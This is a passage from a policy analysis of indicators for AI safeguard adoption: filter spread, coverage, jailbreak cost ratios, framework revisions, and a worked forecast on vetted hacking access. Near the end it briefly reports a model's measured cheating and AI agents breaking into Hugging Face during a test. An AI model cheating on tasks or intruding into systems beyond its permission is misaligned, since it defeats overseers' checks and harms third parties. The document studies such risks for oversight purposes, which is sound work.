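Time to protection is the most direct measure of delay, but a company can shorten the measured delay by testing late. If a model gains a dangerous ability in January and its developer doesn't test for it until June, when the filter goes live, the measured delay is zero even though the real delay is five months. Counting from the date any developer reports the ability in a comparable model would remove most of the incentive to test late.

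Biology filters took seven months to spread from the first company to the fourth, starting with OpenAI's monitor in April 2025 and ending with xAI's filter that November. If a filter on incoming requests doesn't count, the fourth company was Meta and the spread took almost twelve months. Both figures are longer than the four months by which open-weight models trail the frontier on average, according to Epoch AI. None of the gap figures here measures biology separately, but if the same gap applied, people could have downloaded an equivalent model before the fourth company had its safeguard running.

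The fourth company to adopt a safeguard may have been slow because it had no dangerous model to protect. It would be fairer to measure each company's delay from when it releases a model of comparable ability. Spread also can't be calculated until the fourth company acts, but the number of adopters after six months gives an earlier indication.

Nobody publishes figures on safeguard coverage, so someone would have to compile them from each product's documentation. Companies could raise their coverage by counting a weak filter as protection or by closing a little-used route. Coverage should fall before harm rises, since attackers look for unprotected routes.

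### Strength and written promises

The strength ratio comes from FAR.AI's July 2026 tests. Its value of 69 is a minimum because nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models. The ratio rises when the company with the strongest safeguards improves them, even if no product has become less safe. It stays the same if every company makes its safeguards twice as expensive to break. The cost of breaking the weakest safeguard is therefore at least as informative, since attackers can choose which product to use.

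The revision balance is the number of commitments weakened or removed divided by the number strengthened. In Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks, 72% of changes to existing commitments in 2026 weakened or removed them. If the other 28% all strengthened them, the ratio is about 2.6. In Meta's revision it was 11 to 13, or 0.85. But the ratio treats all clauses as equally important, so a company that dropped its promise to pause and tightened five rules about paperwork would score 0.2, which looks like a large improvement.

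### Two past failures

An indicator is worth watching only if it would have changed before earlier failures and not at other times. The scandal over Grok's image tool began in late December 2025, so a fair test uses only what an observer could have seen at the five big American developers on 30 November. Two simple warning rules would have flagged the same companies.

| Warning rule | Companies it flags |
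|---|---|
| A major release in the past year went more than a week without a system card | Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| The company weakened a commitment in its framework during 2025 | Google, OpenAI, xAI |

Both rules flag the same three companies, including xAI. If only the Grok scandal counts as a failure, the other two warnings are false alarms. An observer who expected one failure among the five companies would have given xAI a 20% chance of being the one without the rules, and a 33% chance with either or both. A rule that flagged three of the five at random would have flagged xAI 60% of the time, so this one success is weak evidence that the rules work.

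Coverage is an indicator closer to the actual cause. xAI's November model card covered only a language model, so a coverage table would have had a blank for the image tool. But the AI Agent Index found no public information for 56% of its safety entries, so treating every blank as a warning would produce far more warnings than there are scandals. An observer would have had to ask xAI directly, and would have had only days to do so after the new editing feature appeared.

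The other case is ChatGPT's lack of parental controls, which became a public failure when a teenager's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Character.AI had started sending weekly summaries to parents 154 days earlier, so the spread indicator was already running. The actual warning time was shorter than 154 days because the teenager had died before the lawsuit. The indicator would have given the same warning about any other chatbot company without such controls.

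OpenAI's cuts to testing time also came before the lawsuit, and the Financial Times reported them 137 days ahead of it. But the concern in that report was mainly misuse in biology and security, so it would have been a correct warning for the wrong reason. An alarm set at 20 working days of testing would also have gone off for all nine releases in the table above, so it would give no information about the next one.

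The eight indicators also leave out a model's rate of cheating, which is a reasonable candidate for a ninth. On 26 June 2026, METR published its finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The finding doesn't show which models took part in the attack.

Coverage looks like the most useful of the eight indicators for anticipating harm to customers, provided that somebody asks the companies about blank entries instead of just counting them. The open-weight gap is better for judging how long hosted safeguards against weapons and hacking will matter. Card delays and rewritten frameworks are easy to follow, but they should move a forecast by only a few points.

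### A worked forecast

The following forecast illustrates the method using vetted access for hacking, in which a developer gives its most dangerous hacking help only to users it has checked. OpenAI began such a programme in February 2026, and Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations that April. The forecast's inputs are judgements, which readers with better information can replace.

The question is whether at least six of nine developers will have this safeguard live on 31 December 2027. The nine are those in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. A developer counts if its public documentation on that date shows all of the following:

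- Ordinary customers cannot get some kinds of hacking help from any model it offers.
- Users or organisations that the developer has vetted can get that help now, from the same model or another one.
- The restriction applies in both the app and the developer interface, if the developer runs both.
- The public cannot download the model that gives the restricted help.

Missing or ambiguous documentation counts as a no, as does a programme that the developer has announced but not opened. Two judges decide separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

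The illustration assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic will still qualify and that none of the other seven does yet. Four of those seven then have to adopt the safeguard. The choice of base rate matters enormously here:

| Base rate | Chance per company | Chance that at least four of seven adopt |
|---|---|---|
| New voluntary measures, 2023–2024 Metaculus questions | 1 in 12 | 0.1% |
| Biology filters, after the first two adopters | 3 in 7 | 35% |
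| Frameworks published by the Seoul deadline | 6 in 13 | 42% |

Biology filters are the closest match. They involve the same nine companies, a dangerous ability also triggered them, and about nineteen months have passed since the second company switched them on, compared with the twenty-one months this question allows after Anthropic's restriction. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta followed, while the other four have apparently not documented an equivalent. The 35% comes from

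P = Σ C(7, k) × (3/7)^k × (4/7)^(7−k), for k = 4 to 7

That formula gives every company the same chance, which is clearly wrong. The next step is to estimate each company's chance separately, assuming no major new incident.

| Company | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 85% | Its framework already ties safeguards to dangerous abilities |
| Meta | 70% | It now has closed models and could not rule out high hacking risk in one |
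| xAI | 60% | It has added filters before, but late |
| Alibaba | 30% | It keeps some of its best models closed, but has no published framework |
| Mistral | 25% | It favours open models, but the EU can order changes |
| Z.ai | 15% | Its leading models are open-weight |
| DeepSeek | 10% | Its leading models are open-weight |

The average is 42%, almost the same as the base rate, but the chance of at least four adoptions falls to 30% because only three companies are likely to adopt, and the fourth would have to be one that probably won't.

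Law adds little by the deadline. California and New York require frameworks and incident reports but don't require vetted access. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would start after the deadline. The EU's powers are the exception. They raise Mistral's figure in the table from 20% to 25%, which raises the overall forecast by about two points.

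An incident could matter much more. Suppose there is a 25% chance that, before mid-2027, investigators trace a serious cyberattack to a model from one of the seven, and that this doubles every company's odds of adopting. Google DeepMind's chance would rise from 85% to 92%, and Alibaba's from 30% to 46%. The chance of at least four adoptions would then be 61%, and the final forecast is

0.25 × 61% + 0.75 × 30% ≈ 38%

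Without an incident, an announcement of such a programme by Google DeepMind would raise the forecast only from 30% to 34%, because the announcement is already expected. The same announcement from Alibaba would raise it to 56%. If Google DeepMind ruled out such a programme, the forecast would drop to 9%. It should also fall if an open-weight model matched the restricted models' hacking ability, since developers would have less reason to vet customers for something anyone could download.
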